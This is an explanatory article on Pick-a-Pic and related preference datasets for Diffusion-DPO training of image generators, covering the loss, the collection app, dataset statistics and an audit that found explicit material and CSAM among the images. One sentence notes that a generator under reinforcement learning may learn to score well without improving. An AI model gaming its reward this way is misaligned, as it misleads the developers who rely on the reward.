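# Pick-a-Pic and other crowd-collected image preference pairs as training data for diffusion DPO

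## What is an image preference pair, and how does a diffusion model learn from it?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned images, which teaches it to produce pictures that resemble those images. That resemblance doesn't guarantee that a picture is what the user wanted. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists common failings: wrong object counts, wrong colours, blur, and sometimes explicit content that nobody requested.

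One remedy is to generate two images for the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and train the model further on many such answers. Each answer, together with its prompt and two images, is a preference pair. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public dataset of choices that users of a web app made between generated images. It became the usual source of preference pairs, and papers were still using it in 2026, including *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026). The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which came from work on language models. Its adaptation to image generators is called Diffusion-DPO.

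### Making an image out of noise

Training a diffusion model means damaging real images and teaching a network to undo the damage. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure. Take a clean image x₀, pick a noise level t at random, draw random noise ε of the same shape as the image, and mix the two:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε

As t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noised image xₜ, the noise level and the prompt, and it predicts the added noise ε. The denoising error is the squared difference between ε and the prediction, and training lowers its average over many images, noise levels and draws of noise. The error never reaches zero because many different clean images could have produced the same noised one, so the network's best prediction is the average of all the noise that would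 fit.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the sampling procedure removes part of it. The original procedure typically takes 1,000 steps, though faster ones exist. Early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in detail. Stable Diffusion, the family of models behind most experiments on preference pairs, works in a compressed representation of the image, which saves computation. Two of its models, SD1.5 and the larger, newer SDXL, appear throughout the literature.

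How strongly the prompt steers the picture depends on a setting called the guidance scale. During training, developers blank out the prompt in a fraction of cases, typically one in ten, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

prediction = s × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − s) × (prediction without prompt)

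Here s is the guidance scale. At 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the sampler uses the prediction with the prompt as is. Above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. At 7, for example, the sampler takes seven times the prediction with the prompt and subtracts six times the prediction without it. Images then follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Kirstain and colleagues found that when both images came from the same early version of SDXL, people usually preferred the one made at a scale of 9 to the one made at 3. A choice between two images can therefore depend on the guidance scale rather than on anything in the prompt.

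### What the pair records

An entry in Pick-a-Pic contains a prompt, two images generated from it, and a label marking which image the user preferred, or a tie if the user had no clear preference. Researchers call the preferred image the winner and the rejected one the loser. The entries also include anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* uses to group each person's choices.

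A preference pair doesn't record why the user chose one image over the other, so a user who rejected a six-fingered hand and a user who disliked the colour of the sky leave the same kind of label. It also doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a clear favourite and a near-tie get the same label. Finally, it contains only the finished images and none of the intermediate stages of generation, so the training method has to work around their absence.

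Older datasets asked people to rate single images on a scale. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) lists two, AVA for photographs and Simulacra for generated images. Ratings allow comparisons across prompts, but they depend on people using the scale in the same way. A preference pair needs no scale, but it gives only the order of two images under one prompt.

### From choices to rewards

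To learn from choices, one needs an assumption about how they come about. Nearly all the work on preference pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every image has a number attached to it for a given prompt, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

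The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each image wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the image with the higher reward a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

At a reward difference of 3, the image with the lower reward should still win about one time in twenty, so such a label need not be an error. But the model can't represent lasting disagreement between people, because it gives each image a single reward shared by everyone. Lamba and colleagues point out that two users can reasonably want different colour palettes for the same prompt. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, the fitted difference settles at 0.85 (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3), a compromise that describes neither group. Researchers accept this compromise in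 most experiments on Pick-a-Pic.

To fit the rewards, a network computes r from the prompt and the image, and training minimizes −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. This raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's until the predicted win rates match the recorded ones. The trained network, called a reward model or scoring model, predicts how much people will like an image for a prompt. Diffusion-DPO doesn't use a scoring model in its training loop, but researchers use scoring models to sort the pairs before training and to grade the generator afterwards.

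Most of these scorers build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a shared space where matching ones lie close together.

- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on the choices in Pick-a-Pic.
- HPS, the Human Preference Score, is also a fine-tuned CLIP; Wu and colleagues trained its second version on 798,090 choices by hired annotators, and a third, *HPSv3* (2025), adds images from newer generators and real photographs.
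- ImageReward, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, starts from a different vision-language network, BLIP, and learned from about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
- The CLIP score uses no preference data at all: it is the similarity that an unmodified CLIP finds between image and prompt, which *CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies by 2.5 and cuts off at zero.
- The aesthetic score ignores the prompt and predicts a rating from the image alone, by means of a small network on top of CLIP, as *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes.

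These networks differ considerably in how well they predict people's choices. On held-out choices from Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.5% for PickScore, 66.7% for the first version of HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward and 60.8% for CLIP. The aesthetic score reached 56.8%, no better than a random guess under their scoring rule, which gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie. PickScore had an advantage because it was trained on choices from the same app. ImageReward has a similar advantage on comparisons from its own annotation project, where Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.1%, against 57.4% for the aesthetic score and 54.8% for CLIP. A high score from any of these networks is best read as a prediction of what people like those in its training data would prefer among similar images.

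### The Diffusion-DPO loss

The older way to get from pairs to a better generator has two stages. Developers fit a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to push the generator towards images with a high reward, less a penalty for moving away from where it started:

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence measures how much the new model's distribution of images differs from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

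Lai and colleagues show how DPO folds the two stages into one. The problem above has an exact solution: the best model gives each image the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the same equation reads the reward off the model's own probabilities:

r(image) = β × log( probability under the model / probability under the reference ) + a constant

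The constant depends only on the prompt, which both images in a pair share, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining expression involves only the two generators, so one can train on the pairs directly.

Computing the probability that a diffusion model produces a given image takes a great deal of computation, because countless denoising paths lead to the same image. Diffusion-DPO therefore compares whole paths, splits each path into steps, and samples one step at random per pair. Jensen's inequality for convex functions guarantees that the resulting loss is an upper bound on the intended one, so training lowers that bound. Each step is a Gaussian distribution centred on a point that depends on the predicted noise, so comparing probabilities reduces to taking a difference of squared errors. The stored images come without their intermediate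 denoising stages, so the method approximates those stages by adding noise to the images.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, give the full loss. With ε_θ for the noise prediction of the model in training, ε_ref for that of the reference model, and c for the prompt, it reads:

W = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖², where xₜ is the noised winner

L = the same expression for the noised loser

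loss = −log σ( −βTω × (W − L) )

W is the trained model's denoising error on the winner minus the reference model's error on the same image. It is negative if the trained model is better than the reference at removing noise from the winner. L is the same quantity for the loser. The reference error is subtracted because some pictures are harder for any model to denoise, as a crowded street is harder than a clear sky. If the loss used the raw errors, an easy picture would look like a preferred one.

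The factor T is the number of denoising steps, and it compensates for sampling only one of them. The weight ω may depend on the noise level, but Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that it is usually constant. They draw separate noise for the two images, whereas Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both to make the comparison less erratic.

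A large value of the strength parameter, β, keeps the trained model close to the reference. It magnifies every difference between W and L, so after a small shift the loss is already low and its pull on the model weakens. With a small β, the model has to move much further before this happens. It can then gain more from the preferences, but its images may become less varied and training may become unstable.

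The loss depends only on the gap between W and L, so it can fall when the winner's error drops, when the loser's error rises, or when both rise but the loser's rises more. The simplest alternative, supervised fine-tuning, continues the ordinary denoising training on the winners and discards the losers.

### One pair, with the label right and wrong

Suppose the reference model's denoising error on the noised winner is 0.120 and the trained model's is 0.118, so W = 0.118 − 0.120 = −0.002. On the loser, the reference model's error is 0.150 and the trained model's is 0.151, so L = 0.001. If the combined multiplier βTω is 1,000, the number inside the sigmoid is −1,000 × (−0.002 − 0.001) = 3. Since σ(3) = 0.953, the model in effect gives the recorded winner a 95.3% chance of being the preferred image, and the loss is −log σ(3) = 0.049.

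The size of the loss's slope at that point, called the gradient weight, determines how strongly the pair still affects the model. Here it is 1 − σ(3) = 0.047, so further training on this pair changes the model very little.

Swapping the label while keeping everything else the same exchanges W and L, which changes the number inside the sigmoid to −3. The loss rises to 3.049 and the gradient weight to 0.953.

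| Pair | Inside the sigmoid | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, either label | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Learned, label right | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Learned, label wrong | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

When the model has already learned a pair, a wrong label on it produces a gradient about twenty times as large as the right label would, and in the opposite direction. The ratio is e raised to the number inside the sigmoid, which is 3 here, so it grows quickly as that number increases. With a multiplier of 2,000 and the same errors, the number would be 6 and the ratio about 400.

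This imbalance does not exist at the start of training, when the trained and reference models are identical, W and L are both zero, and right and wrong labels have equal weight. It builds up as the model learns. Zhang and colleagues describe the model under DPO as an implicit preference classifier, and cite earlier findings that classifiers learn the correctly labelled majority first and the mislabelled examples later. The arithmetic fits that account. Suppose ten very similar pairs, nine labelled correctly and one wrongly, are all at the point reached above. The nine correct labels have a combined weight of 0.43, while the single wrong label has a weight of 0.95. The wrong label therefore pulls the model back until the number inside the sigmoid is about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%, the same as the share of correct labels.

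This behaviour is correct under the Bradley-Terry model, because if one person in ten disagrees, the model should be 90% sure. It becomes a fault when the tenth person chose the wrong image by mistake, because the loss can't distinguish a mistake from a real difference in taste. The log-sigmoid causes the unequal weighting. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simplified loss that omits it, so every pair would keep the same weight however well the model had learned it. Other researchers keep a sigmoid and look for losses that tolerate wrong labels.

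### Training from stored answers

In each training step, the program loads a stored pair, adds noise to both images, and obtains four noise predictions, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen reference. It then computes the loss from these predictions and updates the model. Researchers call this offline training because it generates no new images and needs no new judgements from a person or a scoring model.

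Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs fresh images from the current model at every update and a reward model to score them. This is slow and often unstable, and the generator may learn to produce images that score well without being any better. Diffusion-DPO does not generate images during training and has no separate reward model to exploit. It still needs a lot of compute at full scale. According to Yang and colleagues, training SDXL on the enlarged release of Pick-a-Pic takes thousands of GPU hours.

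Diffusion-DPO trains offline, using only the prompts and images in its dataset, whereas a reward model can score images for prompts that no annotator ever saw. The images in the dataset need not come from the model being trained, and the loss includes no check on whether they do. Lai and colleagues recommend pairs from models close to the one being improved, because a learned reward is more reliable for such images. Lamba and colleagues add that a fixed set of comparisons can lose relevance as the model changes. Late in training, the model may produce images quite unlike those in the pairs, and nobody has recorded preferences among these new images. Offline training also provides no way to ask annotators to recheck doubtful labels.

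## How does a web app turn image requests into preference pairs?

The pairs in Pick-a-Pic are a by-product of people trying to get pictures they wanted. Kirstain and colleagues from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Stability AI built a web app that generated images on request and logged its users' choices. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, provided the computing power.

### Five turns with one prompt

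A user types a prompt, and the app generates two images from it. The user picks one or declares a tie. After a pick, the app replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again. This continues until the user edits or clears the prompt.

Suppose a user types "a panda bear as a mad scientist", a prompt from the dataset, and judges five times:

| Turn | Images shown | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
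| 1 | A and B | A | B |
| 2 | A and C | C | A |
| 3 | C and D | C | D |
| 4 | C and E | C | E |
| 5 | C and F | tie | tie |

Kirstain and colleagues describe how the app replaces a rejected image, but not what it shows after a tie.

Five turns produce five pairs from six images, whereas five separate comparisons would need ten images. Image C appears in four of the pairs. Image A wins one pair and loses another, so Diffusion-DPO trains the model to favour A over B and C over A. The labels are consistent but not independent, because all five depend on one person's taste and four depend on that person's opinion of C. If the user liked C for an unusual reason, perhaps because the panda looked like a childhood toy, that reason affects three labels. A user who keeps C out of habit also produces the same labels as one who looks carefully each time.

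A run of n turns uses n + 1 images and shows two per turn, so each image appears 2n/(n + 1) times on average. This is 1.67 for five turns and approaches 2 for long runs. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) count 1,029,802 distinct prompt-image combinations in the 959,040 training pairs of v2, so each image appears 1.86 times on average. If every image had entered through the loop above, runs would average between 13 and 14 turns. This is consistent with the app's log, in which Kirstain and colleagues report 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts, or 14.5 per prompt.

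Long runs also produce few different winners. If a user has perfectly consistent taste and the generator's images vary randomly in quality, a new image displaces the current favourite only if it is the best so far. The chance of that falls from one in three at turn 2 to one in fourteen at turn 13. Thirteen turns would therefore yield thirteen different losers but, on average, fewer than three different winners. Real users are less consistent and sometimes declare ties, so the true numbers will differ, but the loop still tends to produce more different losers than winners. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone would show the model the same few pictures repeatedly.

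When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they weighted each pair in inverse proportion to the number of pairs for its prompt, so that a few heavily used prompts wouldn't dominate. The usual Diffusion-DPO loss has no such weight, so a prompt with a hundred pairs counts a hundred times as much as a prompt with one.

### Recruitment and quality controls

The team advertised the app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit rather than hiring crowd workers. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and explicitly agree to have their prompts and choices released in a public dataset.

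The team used a list of blocked phrases to stop users from requesting explicit content. They also monitored activity logs and banned people who generated such content anyway, ran several sessions of the app at once, or judged images implausibly fast. Each user could initially make at most 1,000 choices, and the team raised this limit from time to time. At the original limit, one person could supply less than 0.2% of the training pairs in v1. The average user supplied 133. Before release, the team removed the banned users' data and any remaining prompts that contained blocked phrases.

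Apart from the content rules, these controls check how people behave, not whether their answers make sense. The app included no test pairs with an obvious right answer and did not ask a second person to judge the same pair, so someone who clicked at random but at a believable speed would have passed every check. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have judged carelessly and that some explicit images and prompts remain.

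### Why two images and a tie button

During a pilot, the team tried showing four images without a tie option, and two images with and without one. Two images with a tie option gave the highest user engagement and the best agreement between raters, though the paper gives no figures for either measure. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "PickaPic-rankings"* shows 25,355 rows, each with four images and one best image. This early log probably comes from the four-image version.

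Showing two images with a tie button yields fewer preference pairs per judgment than showing four. Picking the best of four images implies three pairs, because the winner beats each of the others, while picking one of two implies one pair and a tie implies none. But without a tie button, a user who sees no difference has to pick anyway, which makes the label close to random. This could explain why agreement improved when the team added the button.

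In *GameLabel-10K* (2024), players of a mobile strategy game labelled image pairs instead of watching advertisements. Some chose ties by default, even when one image was clearly better, so the project removed the tie option and let several players label the same pair. The players probably wanted to get back to their game, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users had a reason to choose because they were looking for a better image.

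A tie in Pick-a-Pic doesn't show whether both images were good or both were bad. Annotators in the Boogu Arena, a comparison platform from *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), record the difference by choosing between "tie good" and "tie bad".

### What the dataset stores

The team released the data through Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists 19 fields for each record:

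- the prompt, and the number of pairs that share it;
- an identifier, a web address, the JPEG data and the name of the generator for each of the two images;
- a label for each image, and the identifier of the preferred one;
- the user's anonymous number, the time, and an identifier for the choice;
- an index number and two true-or-false flags, "are_different" and "has_label", which the card doesn't explain.

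The winner's label is 1 and the loser's is 0. In a tie, both are 0.5. For example, one record in a repackaged copy of the dataset on Hugging Face is a tie between two pictures of a professor playing chess with an android. An early version of SDXL made one, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of SD1.5, made the other. The user's request led to 35 pairs in all.

Researchers can use the user number, the time and the image identifiers to rebuild each run in order and see which pairs share an image. But the record has no field for the guidance scale, which the app varied on purpose, so they can't tell from the record alone which choices were due to differences in that scale.

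Kirstain and colleagues also uploaded separate logs of images, choices and downloads. A download may be better evidence of satisfaction than a choice, since people can pick the less bad of two poor images. The preference pairs do not include downloads.

The team sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and split them at random into 500 for validation and 500 for testing. They then sampled one pair for each prompt. The training set contains only pairs whose prompts appear in neither group. The release also includes larger validation and test sets with all the pairs for the held-out prompts. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "pickapic_v2"* describes the same structure for the enlarged release.

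| Part of the dataset | Pairs in v1 | Pairs in v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 583,747 | 959,040 |
| Validation, all pairs | 17,439 | 20,596 |
| Test, all pairs | 14,073 | 20,716 |
| Validation, one pair per prompt | 500 | 500 |
| Test, one pair per prompt | 500 | 500 |

The training pairs in v1 come from 37,523 prompts by 4,375 users, or nearly 16 pairs per prompt. The full v1 test set averages 28 pairs per prompt, so a few prompts with many pairs could dominate a score. The version with one pair per prompt avoids this. Splitting by prompt also keeps all of a prompt's pairs in the same set, but the same user may have prompts in both the training and test sets. The test therefore measures performance on new prompts, but not necessarily on new users.

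### Should the person who wrote the prompt be the judge?

Kirstain and colleagues argue that real users give better preference data than paid crowd workers. A user starts with an idea for an image, which may be incomplete, and writes a prompt that may leave out important details. The user can then compare the generated images with that idea. A paid worker sees only the prompt, and has no personal reason to write imaginative prompts.

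Kirstain's team asked friends and colleagues, whom the paper calls expert annotators, to predict the users' choices on the test set. They scored 68.0%, slightly below PickScore's 70.5%. The team concludes that judges who don't know a user's intentions miss a lot, so researchers should treat users' choices as the standard.

The experiment only partly supports this conclusion. Careless choices by users would also lower the annotators' score, and the results can't separate the two causes. PickScore has no access to what the user had in mind either, so its advantage over the annotators must come from something else, such as tastes that many of the app's users share. The advantage is also uncertain, because with 500 test pairs, chance alone can easily shift a score like this by about two percentage points, which is nearly the whole gap.

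ImageReward's creators took almost the opposite approach. Xu and colleagues started with DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from real users, and selected 10,000 that covered a wide range of subjects. They hired annotators through a professional company, gave them written instructions, and rejected candidates whose answers in a test differed too much from those of the researchers and the other annotators. For each prompt, the annotators:

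- noted its category and any problems with it;
- rated each of four to nine images on a seven-point scale for match to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality;
- ranked the images in five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

The instructions also included rules for conflicts between criteria. For example, annotators had to rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one that matched the prompt better. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to other annotators. After two months, the project had 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

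These rules make the labels more uniform, but a scoring model trained on them partly learns the researchers' own policy. Pick-a-Pic's users followed no criteria. The rankings also reuse images more than Pick-a-Pic does. Nine ranked images with no ties produce 36 pairs, and each image appears in eight of them.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) also used data from self-motivated users for HPS, introduced in *Human Preference Score*. They gathered choices that people had made on the Stable Foundation channel of Discord, a chat service. Kirstain and colleagues put the total at about 25,000 choices over about 100,000 images. Using existing choices meant Wu, Sun and colleagues didn't have to build an app, but Kirstain and colleagues caution that the data may reflect that community's tastes. Pick-a-Pic recruited more widely, though its users were also volunteers interested in generated images.

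For the second version of HPS, Wu and colleagues hired annotators to rank images from several generators. Each annotator had an orientation session, and checkers tested the quality of the work, but there was no fixed standard for accepting an answer because preferences are subjective. Many of the prompts in the dataset, HPD v2, are photo captions or DiffusionDB prompts that ChatGPT had reworded, so the annotators never judged images they had requested themselves.

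No experiment here isolates the effect of who judges the images. PickScore outperforms HPS and ImageReward, but the three scorers also differ in network, training settings and amount of data, so the choice of judges may not explain its lead. Kirstain and colleagues leave separating these factors to later work.

### What newer collections changed

Newer projects often ask several people about each pair. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) collected 26 votes per comparison, more than two million in total, from 144,292 people in 145 countries through mobile apps. People answered separate questions about which image they preferred, which looked more plausible, and which matched the prompt better. They saw the prompt only for the last question. People who answered too quickly had to wait five seconds, and easy questions with known answers caught people who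 weren't paying attention.

With 26 votes on a pair, a researcher can tell a 14-to-12 split from a unanimous choice, which isn't possible with Pick-a-Pic's single label. However, the project used only 282 fixed prompts, and its purpose was to rank four generators rather than to train one.

Public voting sites known as arenas also collect preference pairs. Users see two images for one prompt without knowing which models made them, and they vote for the better one. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the largest arena has millions of votes on more than 50 models. In AI Arena, which the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) introduced, every round compares images from two randomly selected models, whereas Pick-a-Pic keeps the winning image for the next comparison. Smaller sites collect more detailed votes. Visitors to the site behind *BAFIS* (2026) voted separately on bias,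 image quality and match to the prompt, but the site collected only 459 comparisons in one month.

HPDv3, the dataset behind *HPSv3*, is larger than Pick-a-Pic and draws on both hired annotators and self-motivated users. Twenty professional artists first labeled 600 pairs. To take part, annotators had to answer at least 16 of 20 randomly selected pairs correctly, and between 9 and 19 of them then judged each pair in the main set. *HPSv3* trained its scorer only on pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in HPD v2. Some of that increase may come from the images rather than the annotators, because high-quality photographs and newer generators widen the range of quality, and people agree more easily on large differences.

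HPDv3 also includes 331,955 images that users of the image generator Midjourney made on Discord. Midjourney offers four images per prompt, and the user's choice became the label, with no further vote. This part of the dataset therefore resembles Pick-a-Pic's four-image pilot.

The dataset sizes in *HPSv3* let readers compare how often each collection reuses an image. The figures for v2 come from Wu, Ruan and colleagues.

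| Dataset | Who chose | Comparisons | Images | Appearances per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | The prompt's author | 584,000 | 638,000 | 1.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | The prompt's author | 959,000 | 1,030,000 | 1.9 |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 137,000 | 50,000 | 5.5 |
| HPD v2 | Hired annotators | 798,000 | 434,000 | 3.7 |
| HPDv3 | Hired annotators and Midjourney users | 1,170,000 | 1,080,000 | 2.2 |

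By this measure, Pick-a-Pic reuses images less than the other datasets do. But when its pairs share an image, they come from a single user's run, so every label in that run reflects the same person's taste.

Keeping only the pairs that many people agree on removes careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which people reasonably differ. A model trained on the remaining pairs learns about widely shared preferences but little about individual ones. *DyCoRM* (2026) also uses a 70% agreement threshold, but its annotators record their reasons as well. They write a list of criteria for each prompt, revise it until three annotators in a row agree to stop, and compare the two images on every criterion before giving an overall preference. The images come from 14 newer generators, including GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image. The annotation work limits the scale of the project, which generated 21,520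 images, about a fiftieth of the number in Pick-a-Pic v2.

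## What do the prompts ask for, and what does training on them do?

Users of the Pick-a-Pic app could enter any prompt that didn't contain a blocked phrase, and many asked for portraits, monsters and fantasy landscapes. Researchers had usually tested image generators on captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of amateur photos of everyday scenes. Kirstain and colleagues print examples of both, and the table matches some of them by subject. The alpaca prompt in the table comes from CarperAI's *pickapic v1 no images training sfw*, a text-only subset of v1 on Hugging Face.

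| Subject | Pick-a-Pic prompt | MS-COCO caption |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "female portrait photo" | "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle." |
| Bicycle | "photo of a bicycle, detailed, 8k uhd, dslr, high quality, film grain, Fujifilm XT3" | "A man riding a bike past a train traveling along tracks." |
| Dessert | "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city" | "there is a woman that is cutting a white cake" |
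| Computer | "An alpaca working on a computer" | "a little boy wearing headphones and looking at a computer monitor" |

A prompt is an instruction, unlike a caption, which describes an existing photograph. Often much of the prompt concerns how the picture should look. In the bicycle prompt, four words name the subject and ten describe the camera and the finish.

Users often attach the same keywords to different subjects. One user in the CarperAI subset wrote a prompt for a man with branches for arms and another for Death on horseback, and ended both with nearly the same list, including "insanely detailed, photorealistic, 8k, ultra high resolution". Some lists contain contradictory keywords, such as "digital painting" and "fine art photography" in a prompt for a magician. No image can satisfy both, so a user's choice between two magicians is weak evidence of which one matches the prompt.

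Wu and colleagues found the same habit in DiffusionDB, where 28.5% of prompts mention ArtStation, a website for artists' portfolios, and 15% name the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. They point out that these names have the intended effect only if the generator's training data included them.

Other prompts are fragments, such as "saltire" or "pixel portrait", and a few start with a comma, as if the user had deleted the subject and kept the style. "Wild board" is probably a typo for "wild boar". "A hand with exactly 5 fingers" looks like a test of a well-known weakness of image models. Prompts in the subset range from two to about 1,740 characters.

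Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2 as training material on a scale from 0 to 10. They told it to mark down typos, repeated words and prompts that were too easy or too hard, and to give explicit prompts a 0. The average rating was 6.81. "BATMAN" and "A man with a hat" each got a 3. The second has no errors and could pass for an MS-COCO caption, so a low rating can mean that a prompt is plain rather than badly written.

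### A third of the pairs come from one prompt in twenty

The number of pairs per prompt in v1 varies widely around an average of about 16. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with more than 50 pairs make up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but supply 34.9% of the pairs. In the training set of 37,523 prompts and 583,747 pairs, those shares work out to about 1,760 prompts with 204,000 pairs, an average of 116 each. The remaining 35,800 or so prompts average fewer than 11.

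The CarperAI subset keeps the number of pairs recorded for each prompt in v1:

| Prompt | Pairs |
|---|---|
| "A panda bear as a mad scientist" | 1,593 |
| "Astronaut in a massive colorful space" | 931 |
| "young woman 80's big teased hair" | 771 |
| "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear" | 24 |
| "A city alleyway" | 1 |

Several people used the panda prompt. Three of its records have different user numbers, and two of those records are from the same day and one is from a week later. The app may have offered the prompt as an example, or users may have copied it from each other.

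Counting identical prompts understates the repetition, because users also reworded their requests. Two prompts for an anime illustration of the fairy king Oberon have 446 and 489 pairs, and the records shown for them on CarperAI's page have the same user number. If that user made all 935 choices, they contributed seven times as many pairs for these two prompts as the average user did in total (133). Researchers could use the user numbers in the full dataset to measure how unevenly the pairs are spread across people.

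### Correcting for repeated prompts

Kirstain and colleagues applied PickScore's inverse-frequency weights within each training batch of 128 pairs. If the prompt of pair i has nᵢ pairs in the dataset, then:

batch loss = Σ (lossᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ (1 / nᵢ)

During training, each prompt then has roughly the same total influence, so the 1,593 panda pairs together count about as much as the single pair for the city alleyway.

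The drawback is that rare prompts become very influential. If the alleyway pair is in a batch with 127 pairs from prompts of average size, it makes up about 11% of the batch loss, compared with 0.8% under equal weights. A careless choice on that pair affects training as much as 1,593 careless choices about pandas. Kirstain and colleagues don't report a version of PickScore trained without the weights, so it isn't clear how much the weights helped.

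Diffusion-DPO normally doesn't correct for repeated prompts, but FiFA, Yang and colleagues' method for picking a small training subset, limits repetition with a simple cap. It takes at most five pairs per prompt, or ten if five would leave the subset too small. The subset has about 5,000 pairs from 2,000 prompts, or 2.5 per prompt, compared with 14 in their full training set.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single images marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. To train it on Pick-a-Pic v2, Li and colleagues counted an image as desirable if a user had preferred it at least once, which gave 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones. An image preferred in ten comparisons therefore counts once, whereas Diffusion-DPO trains on it ten times. Neither method weights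 images by prompt.

Weighting Diffusion-DPO by prompt would be easy, because every record includes the number of pairs for its prompt, as the Hugging Face card for Pick-a-Pic v1 shows. But no experiment has trained the same model with and without these weights.

### Whose requests are these?

Kirstain and colleagues recommend testing image generators on Pick-a-Pic prompts instead of MS-COCO captions, or at least alongside them. They argue that people mainly use generators to make fictional images that no camera can capture, so prompts from real users are closer to actual demand. Wu and colleagues agree that captions may miss what users want, although about a quarter of the training prompts in their HPD v2 dataset are still MS-COCO captions. Li and colleagues offer some informal support, as they judged example prompts from Playground AI, where people share generated images, to be similar to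 the better prompts in Pick-a-Pic.

The prompts are real requests, but they come from a few months of use by people who found the app through social media in early 2023. Some of them were probably trying out the app rather than looking for a picture they needed. Wu and colleagues object that anonymous users make it hard to check for bias. For their own dataset, they published the gender, age group and education of their 57 annotators and checkers. The app also blocked certain phrases, so the prompts leave out part of what its users wanted.

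Li and colleagues attribute their trained model's strength in paintings and concept art to this crowd's taste for artistic subjects, but their evidence is thin. The model's paintings (5.98) and concept art (5.80) get higher aesthetic scores than its photos (5.37), whereas its photos get the highest PickScore. The paper also doesn't give the same breakdown for SD1.5 before training, so the differences may only reflect the biases of each scoring model.

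The gains from training carry over to other prompts. Yang and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO on the full v2 data raised SD1.5's average PickScore by 0.37 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, 0.25 on the 1,630 prompts of PartiPrompts, and 0.44 on the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark. However, PickScore was trained on the same crowd's choices, so these results show that the crowd's taste transfers to new prompts but don't show whether other people share it.

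### What the phrase filter missed

Blocking phrases can stop users from asking for explicit images in obvious words, but a generator may still produce one from an innocent prompt. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined the resulting images in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* They drew ten random samples of 1,000 pairs from the v1 training set and kept the preferred image from each pair, choosing at random when there was a tie. They then used a detector to list the objects and people in each image, and looked at which items appeared together.

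Abdel Magid and colleagues found pornography, sexualized pictures of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material among these images. In the examples they traced back, the prompts hadn't asked for nudity. "Japanese redhead woman", for instance, produced a naked figure. The filter also missed prompts that explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, including some involving children. The researchers sent the record numbers to the dataset's creators, who promptly took it offline.

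The audit left out the losing images, so it doesn't show that users preferred explicit images to harmless ones. If both images in a pair were explicit, the user had to choose one, declare a tie or change the prompt. In Diffusion-DPO, a pair with an explicit winner and a harmless loser pushes the model towards explicit images, but when both are explicit, the push depends on how else they differ.

Yang and colleagues also found harmful prompts in the test set and removed them by hand before evaluating their models, leaving 446. The standard test set has 500 prompts, so they apparently dropped about one in nine.

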